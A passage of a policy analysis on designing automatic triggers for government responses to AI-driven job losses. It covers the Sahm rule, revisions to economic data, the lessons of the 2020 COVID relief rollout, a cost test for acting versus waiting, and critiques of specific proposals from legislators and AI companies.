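The Senate bill's 0.5-point threshold comes from the Sahm rule. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019) as a way to start sending money to households early in a recession. The committee that dates US recessions often takes a year to announce one. The rule gives a signal when

*U*₃ − min(*U*₃ over the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.5

where *U*₃ is the three-month average of the unemployment rate, in percent.

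Sahm tested the rule on past data and found that it would have signaled every recession since 1970 within months of its start, with no false alarms. But that period included only about half a dozen recessions, and Sahm knew their dates when choosing the threshold. New data provide a fairer test, and in 2020 the rule correctly signaled a recession on May 8, when BLS published the April unemployment rate, although Congress had already acted in March.

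The second new signal was probably a false alarm. On August 2, 2024, BLS reported that unemployment had risen to 4.3 percent in July. The three-month average was 4.13 percent, 0.53 points above its low of 3.6. Output kept growing, unemployment leveled off, and the committee has not declared a recession. Sahm had warned that the rule might be overstating the weakness. Immigration had added many people to the labor force, and unemployment can rise when job seekers arrive faster than firms hire them, even if few people are losing jobs.

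The cost of that false alarm would have depended on the policy. Sahm proposed payments worth about 0.7 percent of GDP, or roughly $200 billion in 2024, when inflation was still above the Federal Reserve's target. Extended benefits would have cost far less because they go only to people who run out of regular benefits. The Congressional Research Service (2026) estimates that states paid $37.7 billion in regular benefits in fiscal 2025, and in most states extended benefits last at most about half as long.

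The Senate bill's rule for ending benefits would have prolonged the mistake. The three-month average stayed between 4.1 and 4.2 percent for the rest of 2024. In the published figures, it did not fall two months in a row until February 2025, so benefits that began in August would have continued until March.

### How late the triggers would be

The three illustrative paths show how long AI would take to trigger different thresholds. The table starts from the October 2026 unemployment rate of 4.1 percent and assumes that every missing job adds one unemployed person and that nothing else changes.

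| Trigger | Fast path | Medium path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month average up 0.5 points in a year | 18 months, 1.3 million jobs missing | 42 months, 1.8 million | 102 months, 3.0 million |
| Three-month average of 5.5% | 25 months, 2.9 million | 49 months, 2.7 million | 97 months, 2.6 million |
| One month at 10% | 36 months, 10.2 million | 72 months, 10.2 million | 144 months, 10.2 million |

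A threshold based on a rise in unemployment responds sooner when job losses accelerate quickly. When job losses build up slowly, the low point used for comparison also rises, and a threshold set at a fixed level responds slightly sooner. The Senate bill uses both kinds. If only half the missing jobs added to unemployment, unemployment would take almost one more doubling time to reach each fixed level.

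### Why a national trigger could miss young workers

So far, the clearest sign of harm from AI is a fall in hiring of young people, which barely affects national unemployment. In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by June, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022 in occupations exposed to AI, while it had grown by about 10 percent in less exposed occupations. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones.

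*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses the household survey to estimate how much that drop could have raised unemployment. Even if every young person missing from exposed occupations had become unemployed, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025, partly because people aged 20 to 24 make up only about 9 percent of the labor force. The Sahm rule is triggered by a rise of 0.5 points in about a year.

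Many of the affected people may not count as unemployed. Atkinson and Yamco found no increase in layoffs, but they did find that fewer people were moving straight into exposed occupations from outside the labor force, for example from college. A graduate who responds by staying in school does not count as unemployed. The survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a computer science graduate who worked in a café and can't find a programming job would appear as an unemployed café worker.

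A government could set a separate trigger for this group, such as a 15 percent shortfall in payroll data. The shortfall reached 15 percent in July 2025 by the measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now use. But the first version of their paper used a different headline measure, which adjusted for changes at each firm and showed a 13 percent relative decline for the same month. Those adjusted estimates have proved more sensitive than the simpler ones to how the data are processed. The gap is also smaller in national surveys, and adjusting for education reduces it.

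The definition of an exposed occupation can change the result too. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three newer AI models rated occupations using the same instructions researchers had given GPT-4 in 2023. The average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. If a law didn't name the occupations it covered, someone could set off or block the trigger by recalculating the scores.

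Atkinson and Yamco had to use 12-month averages because their groups were so small, and these averages trail a steady trend by five and a half months. A government could respond to the faster payroll data with an inexpensive measure, such as help with job searches, then wait for the household survey before committing to a larger program.

### Which vintage counts

First estimates can badly understate a sharp fall in output. On January 30, 2009, BEA estimated that US output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. It revised the decline to 6.2 percent four weeks later and to 8.9 percent in July 2011, and its current figure is about 8.5 percent. Congress passed a stimulus law worth almost $800 billion between the first two estimates.

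The January figure would not have activated a trigger set at a 5 percent rate of decline. A policy that paid out in proportion to the decline would have started, but with less than half the money the current figure implies. The unemployment rate was far more reliable, as BLS first put it at 7.2 percent for December 2008 and now puts it at 7.3 percent.

Revisions can also make a rule look better in tests than it would have been in use. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), the economist Athanasios Orphanides examined the Taylor rule, a formula for setting interest rates:

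interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The *output gap* is the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy can sustain. Suppose inflation is 3 percent and officials estimate the gap at −3 percent. The formula then gives an interest rate of 4 percent. If later data show that the gap was −1 percent, the formula gives 5 percent. Orphanides compared the formula's recommendations using the data officials had at the time with those using revised data, and found considerable differences. A historian using today's data could therefore wrongly conclude that officials had ignored a rule they followed.

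AI could make the output gap even harder to estimate by changing how much the economy can produce. Warsh pointed out that officials observe only economic activity and have to infer the supply side. A trigger should therefore use something that an agency measures directly. Designers should test it on old vintages of the data, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis archives in ALFRED.

The law also has to specify what happens after a revision. It could start or increase payments if the revised figure is worse, without requiring people to repay money they have already spent if the figure is better.

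### Outcomes or causes

The triggers described so far all respond to an outcome, whatever caused it. A causal trigger requires evidence that AI was responsible. This avoids spending money meant for AI's effects on an ordinary recession, but help can't begin until someone establishes the cause.

Trade Adjustment Assistance is an example of this. Congress created the program in 1962 to provide retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs because of trade. A group of workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Labor Department. Investigators then collected records from the employer, and sometimes its customers, to decide whether imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs or whether the firm had moved the work abroad. If they approved the petition, each worker still had to apply to the state for benefits.

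The department had 40 days to decide after someone filed a petition. When Congress widened the program in 2009, a surge of petitions pushed many decisions past the deadline. If a laid-off claims clerk and her coworkers took two months to learn about a similar program for AI layoffs and file a petition, even an on-time decision would come more than three months after the layoffs, while she could be receiving unemployment benefits within weeks.

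Trade Adjustment Assistance reached only a small part of the harm from trade. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared local areas with different exposure to Chinese imports. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, total government benefits rose by about $58 per resident. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for about 23 cents of that, and disability insurance for more than thirty times as much. Most of the affected people who received help got it from programs whose eligibility rules did not depend on trade.

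In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), the economist Benjamin Hyman found that decisions also depended on how lenient the investigator was. He used differences in leniency to compare otherwise similar workers, and estimated that approval raised their earnings by about $50,000 in total over ten years. Because the program helped the people it admitted, delays and refusals did more harm. The Labor Department has been unable to approve new groups since the program's authorization lapsed in July 2022.

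Proving that AI caused a layoff would probably be harder than proving that imports did, because imports are at least recorded at customs. A trigger based on outcomes therefore suits income support, which doesn't require proof of cause. Restrictions on AI do require it, so a trigger based on cause suits them better.

### Current proposals for AI triggers

Several politicians and AI companies have proposed policies that would expand as AI's effects grew. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* favors this design because overreacting and failing to prepare would both be harmful. Lund and colleagues, at the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, argue that preparing for several scenarios, with a clear trigger for each, is more robust than relying on one forecast.

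The proposals differ greatly in how much they specify. In April 2026 OpenAI called for cash, training and wage insurance that expand when AI-driven disruption passes "defined thresholds," but its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* does not define them. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would expand unemployment insurance automatically when layoffs spike, a trigger that would miss a fall in hiring.

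The New York politician Alex Bores proposed an "AI dividend," to begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers," according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). The conditions listed in Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* are mostly outcomes: a sustained fall in labor force participation, falling wages in affected sectors, or rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. Bores' wording seems to require AI to be the cause, but participation also falls as the population ages. Someone could argue that the third condition was already close in autumn 2026, when output was growing fast and employment was not. Without numerical thresholds, the start of payments would depend on the political discretion the plan is meant to avoid.

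Senator Brian Schatz's planned bill would start a "whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters, Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported in February. Waiting two quarters would prevent most false alarms, but losses on the fast path would double in that time.

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August 2026, would tax large AI companies at rates that rise with unemployment. The companies would pay a tax on the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever tax is larger. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that the money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing and child care. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* puts the rates at 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of revenue while U-4, a broader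 unemployment rate, is 5 percent or less, with higher rates when U-4 is above 5 percent.

U-4 includes people who have stopped looking because they believe no work is available, so it would count some discouraged graduates. A sliding scale also makes small errors less important, because a mistake of 0.1 points changes the tax slightly instead of switching a program on or off. But the tax would rise in any recession, even one unrelated to AI. The jobs could also come late, since the government would have to collect the tax and then award competitive grants before anyone was hired.

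### Testing Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic published one of the more detailed plans, which proposes three tiers of response, at unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above historical peaks (Anthropic, 2026). The first tier includes measures that Anthropic considers worthwhile in almost any scenario, such as wage insurance and training grants. The second adds longer unemployment benefits and payments to people who have never found a job. The third could include new taxes and a universal basic income.

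The unemployment rate is the main trigger, a sensible choice because it is familiar and regularly published. Anthropic would also watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income, but it doesn't say what reading on any of these would change the response. Its second-tier help for new graduates would therefore depend on the unemployment rate, which barely reflects their problems.

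A threshold of "about 10 percent" leaves room for argument at 9.6 percent. "Historical peaks" is much vaguer, since unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020 but an estimated 25 percent or so in 1933. Ten percent is also a very late trigger for longer benefits. Congress extended them in June 2008, when unemployment was about 5.6 percent, and in the table above, unemployment takes three years to reach 10 percent even on the fast path. Anthropic itself criticizes EB because its triggers "can fire late and unevenly." It suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states but doesn't give a new formula.

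The plan doesn't specify whether to smooth the data or which vintage to use. In April 2020, a single month's unemployment figure would have moved the country from the first tier past the second. Unemployment was back below 10 percent by August.

Anthropic wants a small government unit to track AI's effects and flag early signals. It doesn't say whether that unit, Congress or the Bureau of Labor Statistics would declare that a tier had begun.

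If states first modernized their benefit systems, as Anthropic recommends, some second-tier measures could start quickly. Others would need new laws. Anthropic would also support rules at this stage to manage how fast firms displace workers, but a 10 percent unemployment rate would not show that AI was the cause. A company that sells AI also has an interest in setting a high threshold for rules that could reduce its sales.

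Temporary support would end as the labor market recovered, while a lasting loss of jobs would call for permanent measures. Anthropic gives no test for distinguishing temporary job losses from lasting ones.

Anthropic presents the plan as an initial framework, so these gaps are not surprising. A legislature could fill several of them by using the Senate bill's formula to start longer benefits well before unemployment reached 10 percent.

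### Rules and discretion

In his August 2026 speech, Warsh refused to commit the Federal Reserve to a formula. He said he wished economists understood the economy well enough to offer "a mechanical, tried-and-true answer" such as the Taylor rule, but he argued that they don't and that the factors that matter most change over time. The false alarm of 2024 supports his argument, since immigration had changed what a rise in unemployment meant, and AI could change it again.

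Warsh also warned that commitments can make officials slower to act. In 2021, he said, the Fed's earlier statements about future interest rates "might well have slowed the policy response to high inflation." The Fed had said it would keep rates near zero until the economy reached maximum employment and inflation reached 2 percent and was on track to exceed it for some time. High inflation alone therefore did not meet its conditions for raising rates. The example counts against badly chosen conditions as much as against rules, since the Taylor rule would have called for higher rates in 2021.

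The reply to Warsh is that discretion also takes time. The Fed's rate-setting committee meets eight times a year and can change interest rates the same day, but Congress needs a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. The Great Recession began in December 2007, and the first emergency extension of unemployment benefits became law on June 30, 2008. A problem on the fast path would more than double in those seven months. Writing about Schatz's bills, Axios warns that AI could change the workforce faster than Congress can agree on a response.

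Warsh's argument is therefore stronger for interest rates than for unemployment benefits, where a false alarm does fairly little harm and a late response leaves people without income. Congress could make the benefits start automatically and keep the power to stop them by a vote, so workers would still be paid if it failed to agree.

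## Deciding whether to wait for the data

A government facing late statistics can legislate with a trigger, act before the figures arrive, wait for them, or help each person who applies, without using national figures. The best choice depends on how likely a large loss is, how much harm it would do during the wait, and how much unnecessary action would cost.

### Four options

| Option | What it needs from the data | Main risk |
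|---|---|---|
| Act now | Enough evidence to think a large loss is plausible | Paying for a problem that never comes |
| Wait, then decide | Figures good enough to settle whether the loss is real and, for some measures, what caused it | Harm during the wait and while lawmakers debate |
| Legislate now with a trigger | One clearly defined figure, published often | Starting late or on a false alarm |
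| Respond to each person's claim | Records about the applicant, such as past pay | Missing people who don't qualify or don't apply |

Members of Congress have proposed versions of all four. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax technology companies now to pay for job training and a stronger safety net. In a list of endorsements published by his office (*Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026), the former White House official Jason Goldman recalls that policy came years too late in the early internet era. Erika McEntarfer, the BLS commissioner dismissed in 2025, also welcomes the bill. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) similarly argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss is no excuse for failing to help workers today.

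Senator Mark Warner has a bill to improve the data first. According to the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), AI is so far mainly changing jobs rather than eliminating them, and lawmakers need timely data to understand its effects.

Senator Ron Wyden's bill of October 2026 combines several approaches. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Even on the fast path, unemployment would take almost three years to reach that level. A new allowance would help gig workers and others outside regular unemployment insurance, whatever the national unemployment rate. People displaced by technological change could also get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained. The retraining support would require someone to decide why each job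 disappeared, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids this problem by proposing more help for people who lose a job for any reason.

### A simple test

Suppose early action would prevent all the harm from a large shock, and the data will settle whether the shock is real after *L* months. Acting now is better if

*p* × *H* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

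where *p* is the chance of a large shock, *H* is the harm it would do each month, and *C* is the cost of acting needlessly. The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected waste from acting now.

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *H* is 10 and *C* is 20, with harm and cost in billions of dollars. A six-month wait has an expected cost of $12 billion, compared with $16 billion for acting now, so waiting is better. A twelve-month wait has an expected cost of $24 billion, so acting now is better. The expected costs are equal for a wait of eight months.

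The same formula gives the lowest probability that justifies acting now, *C* ÷ (*C* + *H* × *L*). Here it is 25 percent for a six-month wait and 14 percent for a twelve-month wait. So a government can have good reason to act against a shock it thinks probably won't happen.

*L* includes only the time needed to publish the data and detect the loss. Passing a law and delivering the help take time whether the government starts now or later. A trigger saves time because lawmakers can pass the law while the data accumulate. If a law takes six months to pass and its benefits take another two months to deliver, help arrives two months after the loss is detected when the law has already passed, and eight months after when lawmakers wait for the data before starting.

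| Option | Help starts if the data take 6 months | Help starts if the data take 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| Legislate now with a trigger | Month 8 | Month 14 |
| Wait, then decide | Month 14 | Month 20 |

If the data take six months, the trigger delivers help as soon as acting now would, without the risk of acting needlessly. If they take twelve months, the trigger delays help by six months and has an expected cost of 12, still lower than the 16 for acting now and the 24 for waiting. These results assume that the trigger never gives a false alarm or misses a real loss.

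### Relaxing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time, with a six-month wait.

| Assumption | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 16 | Wait |
| Early action prevents only half the harm | 6 | 16 | Wait |
| The monthly harm doubles every six months | 17.3 | 16 | Act now |
| The data are sometimes wrong | 16 | 16 | Neither |
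| The measure costs 1 a month and can stop at any time | 12 | 4.8 | Act now |

When early action prevents only part of the harm, *H* should include only the preventable part. If retraining helped only half of displaced workers, the break-even wait would double from eight months to sixteen.

If the monthly harm doubles every *d* months, the total harm over the wait is *H* × (*d* ÷ 0.693) × (2^(*L* ÷ *d*) − 1). The break-even wait falls from 8 months to 7.2 on the slow path, 6.6 on the medium path and 5.7 on the fast path.

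The fourth row assumes that the data miss one in five real shocks, which delays the government's response by another six months, and give a false alarm one time in ten when there is no shock. The expected harm from waiting is 0.2 × 10 × (6 + 0.2 × 6), or 14.4, and false alarms add 0.8 × 0.1 × 20, or 1.6. Waiting is therefore less useful when the data are poor, because the government may still get the answer wrong.

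The last row matters most in practice. If the government can end a measure at no further cost when the data show no shock, the measure wastes money only during the wait. The length of the wait then appears on both sides of the test and cancels out, so acting now is better whenever *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) times the measure's monthly cost.

### When a choice can't be undone

*Metis AI* (2026) summarizes two classic arguments for caution. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open has value when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later compared an irreversible commitment to using up a financial option. Both are reasons to wait before, for example, permanently banning AI in an occupation.

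Waiting can have irreversible effects too. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) uses the example of climate policy, where carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of sudden change favor acting early.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the harm from early intervention often only adds up. Its example is an AI system whose failure damages the systems connected to it. The argument is less convincing for jobs, because a restriction that slowed AI could also do growing harm if it delayed new medicines or higher productivity.

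Governments can also take a small step that makes a later response easier. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models this choice for companies adopting AI. A company can pay a limited amount for a pilot, learn from it, and adopt the technology fully only if that looks profitable. A state could similarly test a wage insurance program in one county. If job losses then spread, the state would already have working software and trained staff.

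Regulators could also slow the change itself. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who can learn about a technology both by waiting and by watching people use more of it. In the model, greater use can't be reversed, and the company may care too little about harm to others. The paper proves that the best policy for the worst case is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far use can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. If such a limit lengthened the doubling time of job losses from 6 months to 12, losses during a nine-month delay would grow 1.7-fold instead of 2.8-fold. But the proof doesn't determine how high the cap should be for AI, and a regulator using two-year-old occupational data could easily set it wrong.

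### Spring 2020

The US response to COVID shows how much of a delay can come from statistics and how much from other causes. A self-employed hairdresser whose salon closed on Monday, March 16, 2020, can serve as an example. The dates below come mainly from the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020), the IRS's *A message from the Commissioner* (2020), and the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021), an audit of the CARES Act, the main relief law.

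| Date in 2020 | Days after the closure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 25, about 11:50 p.m. | 9 | Senate passes the CARES Act, 96 to 0 |
| March 26, 8:30 a.m. | 10 | First surge in unemployment claims published: 3.28 million in a week |
| March 27 | 11 | CARES Act becomes law |
| April 3 | 18 | March jobs report: 701,000 jobs lost |
| April 10 | 25 | First direct payments of $1,200 or more reach bank accounts |
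| April 21 | 36 | Average state first pays the extra $600 a week |
| May 4 | 49 | Average state first pays self-employed people |
| May 8 | 53 | April jobs report: 20.5 million jobs lost |

Unemployment claims for the week ending March 21, 2020 were almost five times the previous record of 695,000, set in 1982. The figure came out five days after the week ended, but the Senate had already voted on the coronavirus relief bill (Business Insider, 2020). The monthly job count did not show the full collapse until May 8. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had warned that its March surveys predated many of the business closures.

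Congress acted without waiting for a national job figure, so the lag in those figures added nothing to the hairdresser's 49-day wait. Officials took 11 days to recognize the problem and pass a law, and carrying it out took the other 38 days, or 78 percent of the wait. If Congress had waited for the April jobs report and acted the day it came out, the average state would have started these payments in mid-June.

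Some people also waited much longer than the average. The time from the law's passage to a state's first payment ranged from 3 to 111 days across states and programs, and most people received their money after that first payment. A later audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that at least 6.2 million people waited a month or more. NECN reported that the share of new recipients who had waited more than three weeks was about 7 percent in January 2020, about 50 percent in summer 2020, and 38 percent in June 2021.

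Auditors mainly blamed old computer systems, too few staff, and late or unclear federal guidance. New claims had risen to ten times their usual level within three weeks. States with modernized systems started the new programs "significantly faster," according to Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021). Upgrading the systems before the pandemic would have helped the hairdresser more than publishing job figures sooner.

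Speed also led to errors and fraud. Self-employed applicants could at first certify their own eligibility, and 40 percent of states skipped required checks against other records. *Unemployment Insurance*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, estimates that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of the benefits paid during the pandemic. The Labor Department considers that estimate too high. States reported recovering only $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments.

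The fraud is not evidence that Congress acted too soon. By late March a large shock was nearly certain, so *p* was close to 1 and the expected cost of acting needlessly was close to zero. The losses came from paying claims without adequate checks, which the states could have prepared in advance.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, was faster and made fewer errors. It sent the first direct payments 14 days after the CARES Act became law, compared with 75 days for similar payments in 2008. GAO put the share of improper payments at around 2 percent. The IRS already had most people's tax records and did not have to establish who had lost work. But this also meant that it paid many people who still had jobs, and some of the poorest were hard to reach because they didn't file tax returns.

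Congress caused another delay at the end of 2020, when it renewed the unemployment programs so late that states had to restart them. The Century Foundation's *Tardy stimulus action causes pandemic unemployment benefit delays* (2021) estimates that the delay cost jobless workers about $17.6 billion in the first four weeks of January. A law that continued the benefits while unemployment stayed high would have helped, but better statistics would not have.

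### Is late data a binding constraint?

A delay is a *binding constraint* if shortening it would bring help sooner. The argument that late statistics are binding for AI has four premises:

1. AI could cause a large loss before official figures can establish it.
2. Officials will not respond adequately until they have those figures.
3. They could then act quickly enough for earlier figures to make a difference.
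4. Later help could not fully repair the harm done in the meantime.

Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *The Iceberg Index*, warning that officials who rely on official statistics may be "reacting to yesterday's disruptions." They estimate that AI can perform skills worth 11.7 percent of US wages, about five times the share in the technology jobs where AI use is most visible. But they say their index does not predict job losses or when firms will adopt AI. It shows where losses could occur, which is not enough to establish the first premise.

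People who expect AI to spread slowly reject that premise. On the slow path, an effect grows by only 30 percent in nine months, so the monthly job count is quick enough to track it. But a slow national average can hide a rapid loss in one occupation, which official data may take years to show fully. The objection is convincing for total employment, but not for single occupations such as claims clerks or junior programmers.

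Experience in spring 2020 supports a different objection, that politics and administration cause more delay than statistics do. Faster data would also make no difference if another task done at the same time took longer. For example, if a state needed a year to replace its benefits software and could start while waiting six months for job figures, getting the figures three months sooner would not bring help any earlier.

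People who see late data as the main limit on the response can argue that a gradual loss of office jobs would be much harder to see than the 2020 shutdown, so the lag would also delay political action. This is plausible, but better data might not be enough to persuade Congress. Democrats lacked a Senate majority when Wyden introduced his bill, and Blake thought it might face long odds. Repairing benefit systems looks like a safer investment in direct help to workers than faster statistics, because it helps in any recession.

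Early data can also be misleading. The Sahm rule probably gave a false alarm in 2024, while the first job estimates for May and June 2025 hid a real slowdown. A government that acts on early figures will make more mistakes, but it can limit the harm by starting with small or reversible measures. For example, it could offer help with job searches after one bad month but wait for stronger evidence before raising taxes. The case for waiting is strongest for measures that would be hard to undo.

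Forecasts from spring 2020 give mixed support to the remaining objection, that experts can judge the situation without official figures, as Congress effectively did that March. Forecasters expected private employers to report 132,000 job losses for March, but the first estimate was 713,000, according to investingLive's *March 2020 US non-farm payrolls data* (2020). By the time they forecast April's losses, they had weeks of claims data to work from. They expected a total loss of 22.75 million, close to the reported 20.5 million, according to Moeller's *U.S. Nonfarm Payrolls Decline Record 20.5 million*.

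Experts disagree far more about AI. In the six-month example, someone who put the chance of a large shock at 5 percent would expect waiting to cost 3 and acting now to cost 19. Someone who put it at 50 percent would expect waiting to cost 30 and acting now to cost 10. Expert judgment can justify cheap precautions that make sense at either probability, but it can't settle whether to adopt an expensive measure.

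### Jobs, inequality, deaths and mental health

The test gives different answers for different harms, partly because money can make up for some of them later.

| Harm | Wait for useful data | Can later help repair it? | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 2 months for the first national figure, years for occupations | Lost pay, yes; a lost home or career, only partly | Pay claims now and set a trigger for longer benefits |
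| Inequality | 3½ to 42 months | Largely, through taxes and payments | Wait for better data or set a trigger |
| Deaths | National count unlikely to show the effect | No | Act on existing evidence |
| Mental health | Under 1 month for emergency visits, longer for causes | Partly, but not after a suicide | Start reversible measures and test them |

A late benefit check can replace lost income, but it may not undo the harm done while the person waited. The 2021 audit cites a news report of one claimant who had lost his home and car by the time he was paid. This is a reason to start benefits when each person files a claim, without waiting for official statistics. But restrictions on AI could block valuable uses, and they require evidence that AI caused the harm, which may take years to gather. Under the test, early restrictions are justified only if the likely harm is very large or the restriction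 is easy to reverse.

Waiting is easier to justify for inequality. If later taxes and payments could repair 80 percent of the harm, *H* in the original example would fall from 10 to 2, and the break-even wait would rise from 8 months to 40, almost as long as the 42-month wait for CBO's figures on income after federal taxes. This assumes a future government would be willing and able to tax the gains. If the new owners of wealth could move it abroad or use it to block the tax, waiting would do more harm.

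The national death count might never show whether job losses from AI are raising mortality, because even a sharp rise in deaths among displaced workers could be too small to stand out in it. Instead of waiting for it, a government would have to act on existing studies of job loss or link employment records to death records. The Pennsylvania study found a link between lost earnings and mortality, which suggests that replacing lost income might save lives, but the study did not test this.

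Chatbot safeguards are unusually easy to reverse, since a company can add or remove one within a day. But a badly designed safeguard could cut off people whom the chatbot was helping, so a company could first introduce a new one for randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else. A fairly small trial might detect changes in loneliness within weeks, but suicide attempts are much rarer and would require a larger trial. At the US rate of about 1 percent of people a year, a one-month trial would need nearly 2 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change. The largest AI companies have enough users for this, but they would also need hospital records or follow-up surveys to learn who had attempted suicide.
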